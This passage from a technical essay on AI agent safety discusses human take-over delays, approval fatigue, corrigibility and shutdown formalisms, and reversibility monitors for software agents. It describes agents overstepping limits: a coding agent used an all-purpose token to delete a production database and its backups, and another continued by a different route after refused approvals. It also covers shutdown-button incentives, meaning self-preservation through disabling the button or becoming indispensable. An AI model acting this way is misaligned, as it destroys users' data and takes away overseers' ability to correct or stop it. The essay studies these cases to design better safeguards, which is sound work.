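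Designers can correct this by calculating what the fallback, rather than the planner, could achieve with its own skills, permissions and information. Combined with weights on the terminal set, this calculation gives q from the shortcut example, the fallback's chance of keeping the system safe and reaching the terminal set.

A penalty on lost options can still be useful alongside a constraint on q. When the drone scares the nesting seabirds off their eggs, q does not change. But if the drone's model includes the colony, every state in which those eggs hatch becomes unreachable, so relative reachability would penalize the flight.

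## When the fallback is a person

For many AI agents, the fallback is a person who can override them. A state is then recoverable only if that person can notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the system becomes unsafe. They also need the authority and the means to act. For example, an engineer who spots a wrong payment can't correct it without permission to cancel it.

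The person's delay is a sum:

τ = t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act.

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's take-over into similar phases: perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The agent keeps acting during these phases, so the monitor has to account for every state the agent could reach in that time, as it does with a slow controller.

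Suppose a software agent takes 30 actions a minute. After it makes a harmful change, the person serving as the fallback needs one minute to notice, one and a half to understand what happened, half a minute to decide and one to act. In those four minutes, the agent can take 120 more actions. The state is recoverable only if the person can repair the first change and everything built on it.

The 120 actions have to be repairable together. Each may be reversible on its own, but some may remove what the person needs to undo others, as with the deletions of the two file copies. Even if the person can undo all 120, doing so at two minutes each takes four hours, which is too long if the harm spreads within an hour. If nobody is on duty for eight hours, the agent can take 14,400 actions before anyone notices.

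Designers can also limit the agent's rate of action to what the person can repair. If the person can repair only 40 further actions and there is a four-minute delay before they take over, the agent may take at most 10 actions a minute. Alternatively, the monitor can pause the agent as soon as it detects trouble and leave the repair to the person. This works only for problems the monitor recognises, and only if the system can wait safely, which is often true of a software agent but not of a fixed-wing drone over the sea.

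### How long drivers take

The best measurements of human take-over come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then prompt the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these take-overs and defines take-over time as the interval from the prompt to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one large set of results from the literature, take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

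At 20 metres per second, a car covers 54 metres in 2.72 seconds and 396 metres in 19.79 seconds. A margin based on the average response time would be too short for many drivers, because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis used average times, so individual drivers could have taken much longer.

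Drivers also need time to regain control after their first steering movement. In a simulator experiment with 540 take-overs, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured an average of 3.12 seconds for the reaction and another 3.89 seconds before the driver regained control of the vehicle. The second phase lasted up to 21.2 seconds. A margin that covered only the reaction would leave out more than half of the average delay.

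Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*. Take-over times were 64.7% shorter with alerts, which suggests that much of the delay comes from noticing the need to take over. Shorter times were also associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Reaction speed alone is therefore a poor measure of the fallback, though this doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes, since dangerous situations could produce both.

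The evidence on urgency conflicts. Sekadakis and Yannis found that urgent requests were associated with 36.7% longer take-over times, whereas *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter times in more urgent situations. Designers therefore shouldn't count on an emergency to make people respond faster. The larger meta-analysis also found that drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster when they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment.

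When the fallback is a person, the margin can be too wide. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes much too early. Drivers may mistake an early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

These figures probably overstate how well a person supervising a software agent would do. The driver hears an alarm, sees the road and has familiar controls. The supervisor may have to notice the problem without an alarm and then read through a log to find out what the agent did.

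### Approving one request after another

Many software agents ask a person to approve individual actions before they run. If the agent waits for the answer, a slow response delays the task but allows no further actions. Safety then depends on whether the person recognises a dangerous request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

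The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic used it to justify making its own classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that even a several-fold improvement would leave a weak safeguard.

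*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do; some reports fell into both groups. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach.

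The command in Anthropic's test was dangerous by itself. Erosion is harder to catch, because the request that takes the system out of the recoverable set may look just like the ones before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. For the drone, such a display would need to show both the length of the next leg and the slack left after it.

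#### When the approver is also the fallback

Approving requests uses attention that a person needs to notice trouble. Suppose one person supervises several agents that together take 30 actions a minute. Three of those actions need approval, and each approval takes 15 seconds, so approvals fill 45 seconds of every minute. Suppose also that noticing a problem takes one minute of undivided attention. With only 15 seconds free each minute, the person needs four minutes to notice it, and in that time the agents can take 120 actions instead of 30.

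If the person spent only 5 seconds on each approval, noticing would take 80 seconds, but the quicker reviews would probably catch fewer dangerous requests.

In the enlarged state, the person's attention is part of θ, the condition of the fallback. Each doubtful action that a monitor refers to the person uses up some of that attention, even if the action turns out to be harmless. The monitor can limit this by capping its requests and reserving them for actions that use a lot of slack. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

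Having one person approve commands and another serve as the fallback protects the fallback's attention. It also helps when the approver has misunderstood something, because someone who approved a command thinking it was harmless may be slow to suspect it when things go wrong.

### Stopping and recovering

Even a person who reacts in time may only be able to stop the agent. Stopping means that the agent takes no further action. Recovery means that the whole system stays safe from then on. A shutdown command can work perfectly without achieving that:

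| Before shutdown | After a perfect shutdown | What recovery also requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has started jobs on other servers | The jobs continue | A list of the jobs and permission to cancel them |
| The agent has emailed customers the wrong price | Customers act on it | Corrections and perhaps refunds |
| The payroll now depends on the agent | Nobody gets paid | Another way to run the payroll |
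| A drone is flying over the sea | It falls into the water | A flight home |

Shutdown is therefore a fallback with its own recoverable set, the states from which the system stays safe without the agent. The set can shrink while the off switch keeps working. If a company hands its agent one routine task after another and staff forget how to do them, each handover may be harmless, but eventually the company can't turn the agent off safely.

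Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* (2016) illustrates the difference with an AI that paints a car pink by building self-replicating nanomachines. Switching off the AI leaves the nanomachines running. An "abort" command would make them all destroy themselves only if the AI had designed them to do so from the start, so the monitor would have to require a working abort plan before approving the first nanomachine.

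### What corrigibility requires of a shutdown

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015), with four informal criteria. The system should tolerate or assist correction, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down. The last two criteria concern keeping the fallback available.

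The formal version is narrower. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only agents that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its task. This version does not require it to repair a broken button.

The difficulty is choosing how much reward to give the agent for shutting down. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutdown is worth c, and the programmers will press the button with probability ½. The agent can disable the button, but doing so reduces its reward by 1. It expects 5 + c/2 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button if c is below 8. If c is above 10, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Setting c to 10 removes both incentives, an approach called utility indifference.

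But this agent also has no reason to maintain the button. If the button is already broken, the agent gets 10 without repairing it. Repairing it carries a penalty of 1 and would give an average of ½ × 9 + ½ × 10 = 9.5, so the agent leaves it broken.

Soares and colleagues do not require that shutdown restore safety. They assume that the programmers can already specify safe shutdown behaviour, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining it is "a difficult problem in its own right". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures, and lets shutdown behaviour depend on the circumstances because different situations may call for different behaviour.

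#### Requiring shutdown to be harmless

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add the missing requirement. They point out that an obedient agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible person won't turn off something they can't do without. Their definition, shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

1. Obedience: the agent and any agents it created shut down on request.
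2. Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse on average, given what they know.
3. Caution: shutting down has an average value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome for the person.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three benefits the person on average, or at least does no harm.

Caution comes close to requiring recoverability, but it concerns the average value of shutdown. If shutdown is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and −8 in the tenth, the average is 0.1, so the agent counts as cautious even though shutdown does serious damage in the tenth case. A per-step check would have to require that shutdown be harmless from every state the agent might reach.

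#### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five ranked objectives, each with enough weight to override those below it: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The fourth objective extends attainable utility preservation to agents that are unsure of the current state.

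The second objective penalises any change in the predicted chance that the switch works. As written, the formula cannot detect a broken switch, because it counts the switch as working if using it leads to an "off" state, but defines the off states to include every state that using the switch leads to. Designers would need a separate definition of "off", such as the agent's processes having ended.

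Nayebi also models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs up to 1. Each action may raise it by an amount that the designers choose, and a corrigible agent must not raise it more, on average, than doing nothing would. This idea suits erosion well, but the bound that Nayebi proves is weak. Even if the agent makes no other error, the chance that the meter exceeds λ at some point in T steps is at most

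e^(−λ²/(2T)).

For λ = 0.9 and the 120 actions in the earlier example, that is 99.7%.

None of the five objectives directly requires that shutdown restore safety. The fourth might account for delegated jobs or a payroll that depends on the agent, but only if the designers include auxiliary goals that these affect. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution, but caution applies only to the starting state. An agent could therefore satisfy it at the start and become indispensable later.

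One of Nayebi's own proofs shows that a fully corrigible agent can still cause harm. In its example, letting the agent act is worth −2, shutting it down is worth −1, and the person always approves the action. Shutdown would have reduced the loss but not eliminated it.

The vigilance assumption is also demanding, because Nayebi's agent asks for approval before every action. At 30 actions a minute, the person would have two seconds to judge each one, and the proof holds only if they stop every action that is worse than shutdown given the information they have.

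#### Whether anyone can check an agent for corrigibility

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and misbehaves if it finishes. An algorithm that could check every such agent could also tell whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible.

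Nayebi then claims that the question becomes practical to answer when the number of steps is limited. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of a violation within that limit. But the test in the proof simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would usually pass.

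More simulations could detect lower rates, but no finite number can establish that the rate is zero. Determining whether it is exactly zero is hard even for short runs. For example, an agent could randomly guess a solution to the logic puzzle from Moldovan and Abbeel's proof and misbehave only if the guess was right. Proving this agent safe would mean proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

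These limits apply to predicting what an arbitrary agent will do. A per-step check avoids them because it tests whether a known fallback works from the states an action might lead to. When the fallback is a person, the check needs a reliable upper bound on how long they take to respond, which unannounced drills can provide. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses take under four minutes, an operator needs 59 independent drills in which every response takes under four minutes. The drills also have to resemble the failures the person will face.

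## Checking recoverability for software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that edit a file, query a database or send an email. The usual per-step check is to approve individual calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a process in which the developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run pauses and the application receives the proposed call and a saved copy of the run. A person or an automatic policy approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the saved copy.

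An approval can go out of date while the run waits. Suppose a reviewer confirms on Monday that a backup exists and approves a database change. If another agent deletes the backup on Tuesday and the run resumes on Wednesday, the change goes ahead without the backup.

For security work, OpenAI recommends comparing a call's target, arguments, identity and timing with an agreed scope, and refusing the call if the review times out. These checks show whether the agent is allowed to make the call, but not whether the fallback would still work afterwards. Even an attentive reviewer often cannot tell that from the call alone.

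### Four approved steps

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database. The fallback is a rollback script that runs under its own account and loads the newest backup made before the damage. Separate storage holds 30 days of nightly backups. Staff always notice damaged records within 5 days, which leaves a margin of 25 days.

An agent that maintains the system proposes four changes, each for a plausible reason:

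1. Shorten backup retention from 30 days to 7, because storage is expensive.
2. Move the backups to the production volume, the disk that holds the live database, because it has free space.
3. Rotate the restore credential, which means replacing the password that opens the backups, because company policy requires it.
4. Migrate the schema, the layout of the database's tables, because a new feature needs it. This removes an old column.

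In step 3, the agent gives the new credential to the backup program but not to the rollback script. The nightly backups continue to succeed, so nobody notices.

| After step | Can the script repair damaged records? | Can it recover from losing the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes, with 25 days to spare | Yes |
| 1. Shorter retention | Yes, with 2 days to spare | Yes |
| 2. Backups moved | Yes, with 2 days to spare | No |
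| 3. Credential rotated | No | No |
| 4. Schema migrated | No | No |

If the fallback has to survive the loss of a disk, the system leaves the recoverable set at step 2. If it only has to repair damaged records, the system leaves at step 3. But the company may not discover this until after step 4, when someone needs the missing column and the script cannot open the backups. A person can still issue a new credential, but the last backup that contains the column expires a week after the migration, instead of a month after it under the original retention period.

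A check based on whether actions are reversible would misjudge the first three steps. Step 1 is irreversible because it deletes the 23 oldest backups, and a longer retention setting does not bring them back, but the fallback still works. Steps 2 and 3 are easy to reverse by moving the files back or updating the script, but they disable the fallback until someone does that.

Other simple checks also miss the problem. A check that the live database is working passes through the first three steps, and a check of whether last night's backup succeeded passes after all four. To detect step 2, the monitor has to compare where the backups and the live data are stored. To detect step 3, it has to run the rollback script under the script's own account, because a trial restore with the agent's credential would succeed even if the rollback script could not.

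The company should issue the new credential, run a trial restore with it, and only then cancel the old one. A monthly trial would be too infrequent, because an agent can complete all four steps between trials.

Step 4 needs its own trial. Even if the credential works, the current application may not be able to use the old backups, because they have the old schema. The monitor can test this by migrating a copy of the database, running the rollback on the copy, and checking that the application works with the result.

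### A production database deleted with its backups

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud host Railway.

The agent searched the company's code and found an access token created for managing web domains. The token permitted every operation, including deletion. The agent used a single call to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. PocketOS was left with a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere. Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation, and its chief executive later said this was the documented behaviour.

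PocketOS was already in the position that the example reaches at step 2. Its live data was intact, and its recent backups might have repaired a bad edit, but losing the volume would destroy the backups too. One call did the damage, but earlier decisions about where to store the backups and what the token could do had determined how much that call could destroy.

A monitor that predicted the state after the call would have found neither the database nor a recent backup, and could have rejected the call. But a monitor can reject only calls that pass through it, and an agent with a command line and an all-purpose token may be able to contact the host directly. The host and the token's permissions therefore have to enforce the limit too.

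### Five classes of reversibility

Approval rules need some way to decide which calls to pause. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
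| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a record of the complete state exists, the agent can already write that state back without a person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

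The same conditions can be used to check the rollback script. Step 1 removes the record of damage more than seven days old. After step 3, the script can no longer restore the data without help. The third condition fails if customers have already acted on a wrong record.

The classifier uses the tool's name and arguments, so it can treat a preview of a file edit differently from the edit itself. It assigns any call it does not recognise to R4. A company can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, but the lower class applies only if the classifier receives confirmation that the save succeeded. The classifier does not make the copy or test whether anyone can restore it.

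Credential changes belong to R3, so the software would ask a reviewer to approve step 3. The class gives the reviewer a reason to look more closely, but they would still have to discover that the script needed updating. A reviewer who sees only a routine password change may well approve it.

#### How later edits make an undo destructive

Suppose an agent changes one paragraph of a shared file, and a colleague then corrects another. If the agent restores its saved copy, it removes its own mistake and the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a file and three ways of undoing the edit. All four versions gave the same results:

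| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file has not changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops without undoing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| The same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops without undoing | Stops without undoing |

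Git records a project's history as a series of commits, and the registry that accompanies the classifier lists these commits as restorable. The usual undo, which steps back one commit, worked in an ordinary case, but Waghmare and Sufi found two exceptions. If a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the contributor's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place. When the agent committed during an unfinished merge, the undo restored the files but lost the information that a merge was in progress.

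Their tests with SQLite, a small database system, show why comparing the database after an undo with its original state can mislead. The agent created a table, another user added a row, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the user's row was gone. A safer undo checked for later changes first and left the table in place if it found any.

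Changes to existing rows had a similar solution. The tool committed each update before it returned, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. If the software had saved the old value, it could reverse the update without affecting later edits to other rows. If the same row had changed since the update, the reversal did nothing.

An undo can become harmful while the agent does nothing. This form of erosion happens when other people build on the changed state, so reverting it would discard more of their work. A monitor has to include that work in its safety requirement and test the undo against the present state, even if the same undo was harmless an hour earlier.

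#### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It classifies 333 tools as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's team drafted the registry with AI assistance, so these counts reflect the team's judgements, not how often real actions prove irreversible.

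The only review came from Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, who rated 148 tools. For 139 of them, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools and were higher for 67. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, he put one in that class. The paper acknowledges that his review is not independent agreement, and the differences suggest that the definitions leave a lot open to interpretation.

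The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules. The recovery tests provide better evidence, although they used a few deliberately chosen cases on local test data. Later edits came one at a time, so the tests do not cover two people writing at once. They also do not cover expired backups or changed permissions, which are the problems in steps 1 and 3.

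### Searching for an undo, or preparing one

A monitor can look for a way to undo the proposed call instead of giving each tool a fixed class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this using a handwritten list of which actions undo or compensate for which others, and a description of the current state. The system rebuilds that description at every turn from the database and the calls made so far.

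The search produces a candidate undo sequence π and gives each step u a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. The score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u).

An exact undo can score up to 1, and an irreversible action scores 0. A compensating action scores w(1 − L), where w is the list author's confidence and L is the loss that remains after compensation. If w is 0.95 and L is 0.1, the score is 0.855. The monitor refuses any call that scores below 0.80, so it approves this one.

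This rule can miss losses that add up. If each of ten flight bookings has a 10% cancellation fee, the monitor may approve each one separately, even though cancelling all ten would cost as much as one booking. The monitor would need to keep a running total across calls, as with the risk limits for whole runs.

Kang and colleagues use the current state, which is an improvement on a fixed label, but they do not simulate the complete state after the call. Suppose the list includes "restore from backup" as an undo for deleting a database if a backup exists. A backup existed before the PocketOS deletion, so the search could have found it and approved a call that destroyed both the data and the backup.

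Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They tested six models in each setting, and the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 comparisons. For four of the six models, the airline score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, the score of one of the stronger models fell by 0.24. The monitor most often blocked retail calls for returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request even though nobody can fully undo them.

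The gains may not come from the search. When Kang and colleagues removed every undo relation that the airline's tools could use, the monitor blocked almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in a comparable test. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the monitor prevented.

#### Going back when the request changes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses reversibility to decide how much work to undo when a user changes a request mid-task. It divides actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions can be undone exactly, compensable actions can be corrected but not exactly undone, and irreversible actions can be neither undone nor corrected.

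When a new request arrives, the system looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can, and continues with a new plan. If the agent has booked an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, the system can keep the research from before the booking.

In tests with 144 simulated runs per method, this approach discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The quality of the results was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, as scored by a language model.

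Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt, whatever its planning ability. This is plausible, but they treat an action's reversibility class as fixed, which is wrong for the file with two copies and for the rollback script. Their experiments used simulated tools with assigned classes, so they did not test what happens when an earlier action disables an undo.

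#### Saved states and compensating actions

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares to undo an action before the action runs. The system saves the agent's local files and running programs at chosen points. It cannot save a remote service this way, so it records a compensating action for each remote change. To roll back, it applies those actions in reverse order and restores the local files and programs.

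For a remote database, a proxy between the agent and the service handles each change as follows:

1. It saves the old values of the rows that the change will affect.
2. It makes the change.
3. It records which rows the change affected, so that a rollback can delete new rows and restore old ones.

All three steps succeed or fail together. If the proxy does not know how to compensate for a request, it rejects the request before execution. The decision depends on the type of request, but the saved values come from the database's state at that moment.

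Guo and colleagues built the remote part only for SQL, a standard language for database commands. They also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. If someone does, restoring an old price could erase that person's later correction, as in the file tests. A conditional undo would help, but it would sometimes leave the rollback incomplete.

On 50 database tasks, saving after every request and rolling back at the end added 3% to the total time, so frequent saving is practical. Guo and colleagues also let an agent return to earlier points in games, which raised its score 15-fold in a Mario game and by 40% in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. These gains show that going back can help an agent explore, but they provide little evidence about recovery from harmful actions, because a game can restart without affecting anything outside it.

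A restored agent may also repeat its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Guo and colleagues address part of this problem by telling the agent what happened after the restore point.

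The four methods use different amounts of information about the present:

| Method | Basis for its decision | Use of the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | The tool, its arguments and declared rules | Can require a confirmed copy and track whether the agent has read data |
| Kang and colleagues | Whether an undo sequence scores at least 0.80 | Checks conditions for the undo before the call |
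| Zhai and colleagues | The action's fixed class and the new request | Does not update the class |
| Guo and colleagues | Whether the proxy can compensate for the request | Saves the present values for a later rollback |

### Learning whether failure is still avoidable

None of these methods calculates whether any series of future actions can still avoid failure. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a language model to estimate this. They adapt Hamilton-Jacobi reachability's value V, which is negative when no way of acting can avoid failure.

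Their version replaces the exact state with z, the agent's internal representation of the text it has received and the actions it has taken. The margin ℓ measures the distance from failure, such as metres to an obstacle or dollars left in a budget.

The model learns a related value Q(z, a) for taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. If s′ and z′ are the next state and its representation, the training rule is

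Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where the maximum covers all next actions a′ and γ is a number up to 1. When the system runs, the monitor lets the agent act if Q is positive. Otherwise, it uses the action that the trained model considers safest. The same model therefore provides both the monitor and the fallback.

A value of γ below 1 makes learning more stable, but it gives extra weight to the immediate margin. Suppose the margin after an action is 10, but the best value available from there is −1. With γ at 0.9, Q is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so the monitor approves an action that leads to certain failure. With γ at 0.99, Q is −0.89 and the monitor rejects it.

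#### Driving and shopping

In the driving test, the model received a written description of a simulated road and chose between steering left, steering right and going straight. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a version that had access to the exact state and with other language models:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
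| Trained on text and long-term outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on long-term outcomes clearly helped. But the monitor recognised only 56% of the actions after which the learned fallback would fail. It approved the other 44% because it overestimated the fallback. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to keep the system recoverable.

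Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a fallback that had performed well by itself did not make the monitor much more successful, because it often intervened too late to prevent a crash.

The shopping test had a similar structure. An agent had to bring a shopping cart below a $50 budget before checkout, with time for only a few changes. Suppose every item costs $12 and the fallback can remove at most five. It can reduce a cart of nine items to $48, but a cart of ten only to $60. Adding the tenth item makes overspending unavoidable, even though checkout has not happened yet.

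The fallback also has to remove the right items. In one run, an untrained model removed cheaper ones and left the cart over budget. The test used only eight starting carts. The trained model succeeded with seven (87.5%), compared with five (62.5%) for the same model before training. GPT-4o, a larger model, also succeeded with seven, without special training.

The method needs a simulator that shows the long-term results of actions. For the backup example, the simulator would have to include expired backups, changed credentials and a rollback script that fails. If the simulated backup always worked, the model would learn to rely on it.

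### What a sound check would need

For the company in the backup example, the state has to include more than the live database. After each approved action, all of these conditions must hold:

- The company keeps backups for longer than staff need to notice damage.
- The backups survive every failure that the fallback has to repair.
- The script's own account can read the backups and write to the database.
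- The current application can use the restored data, or the script can restore an older version of the application too.
- The rollback preserves legitimate later work, or stops and asks a person.

These conditions describe the fallback's resources, just as k describes the drone's consumption on the flight home. Including them in the state allows the induction argument to cover actions that weaken the fallback without changing the live data.

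The monitor also needs evidence that the restore works. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough, and ask for a verified recovery path. For the company, that means applying a proposed change to a copy of the system, running the real script there, and checking the result. The trial has to use the script's own permissions and finish within the time a real emergency would allow.

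If a full restore takes three hours, the company cannot run one before every call. It can limit trial restores to changes to the database's structure or to anything the script uses. It can also protect most of those assets from the agent, for example by keeping backups under an account the agent cannot use, in storage that blocks deletions for 30 days. The agent then cannot carry out the first three steps, so the monitor only has to test the migration. With recent backups protected like this, PocketOS would have lost much less data.

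Disclosures need different treatment because restoring a backup does not undo what outsiders have learned. A later action can sometimes limit the harm, as when a company cancels a password that an agent has published, but the company cannot restore patients' privacy after an agent publishes their medical records. The monitor therefore has to treat an unauthorised disclosure as a breach of the safe set and prevent it, even if every system can return to its earlier state.

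Waghmare and Sufi use a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the monitor treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, some of which contained attacks. It would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the action responsible, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that paused every change.

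The other 11 cases depended on treating a web page visit as a possible disclosure, since a web address can carry data to the site's operator. In 1,209 runs without attacks, the two rules caused almost the same number of pauses, 1,904 and 1,895. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the analysis cannot show what the agent or its user would have done after a pause.

Some disclosures are side effects of other actions. Waghmare and Sufi's current rules classify a change that also sends notifications by whether the change itself is recoverable. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if it emails the new time to 40 guests. The agent can move the meeting back, but some guests may already have changed their travel plans.
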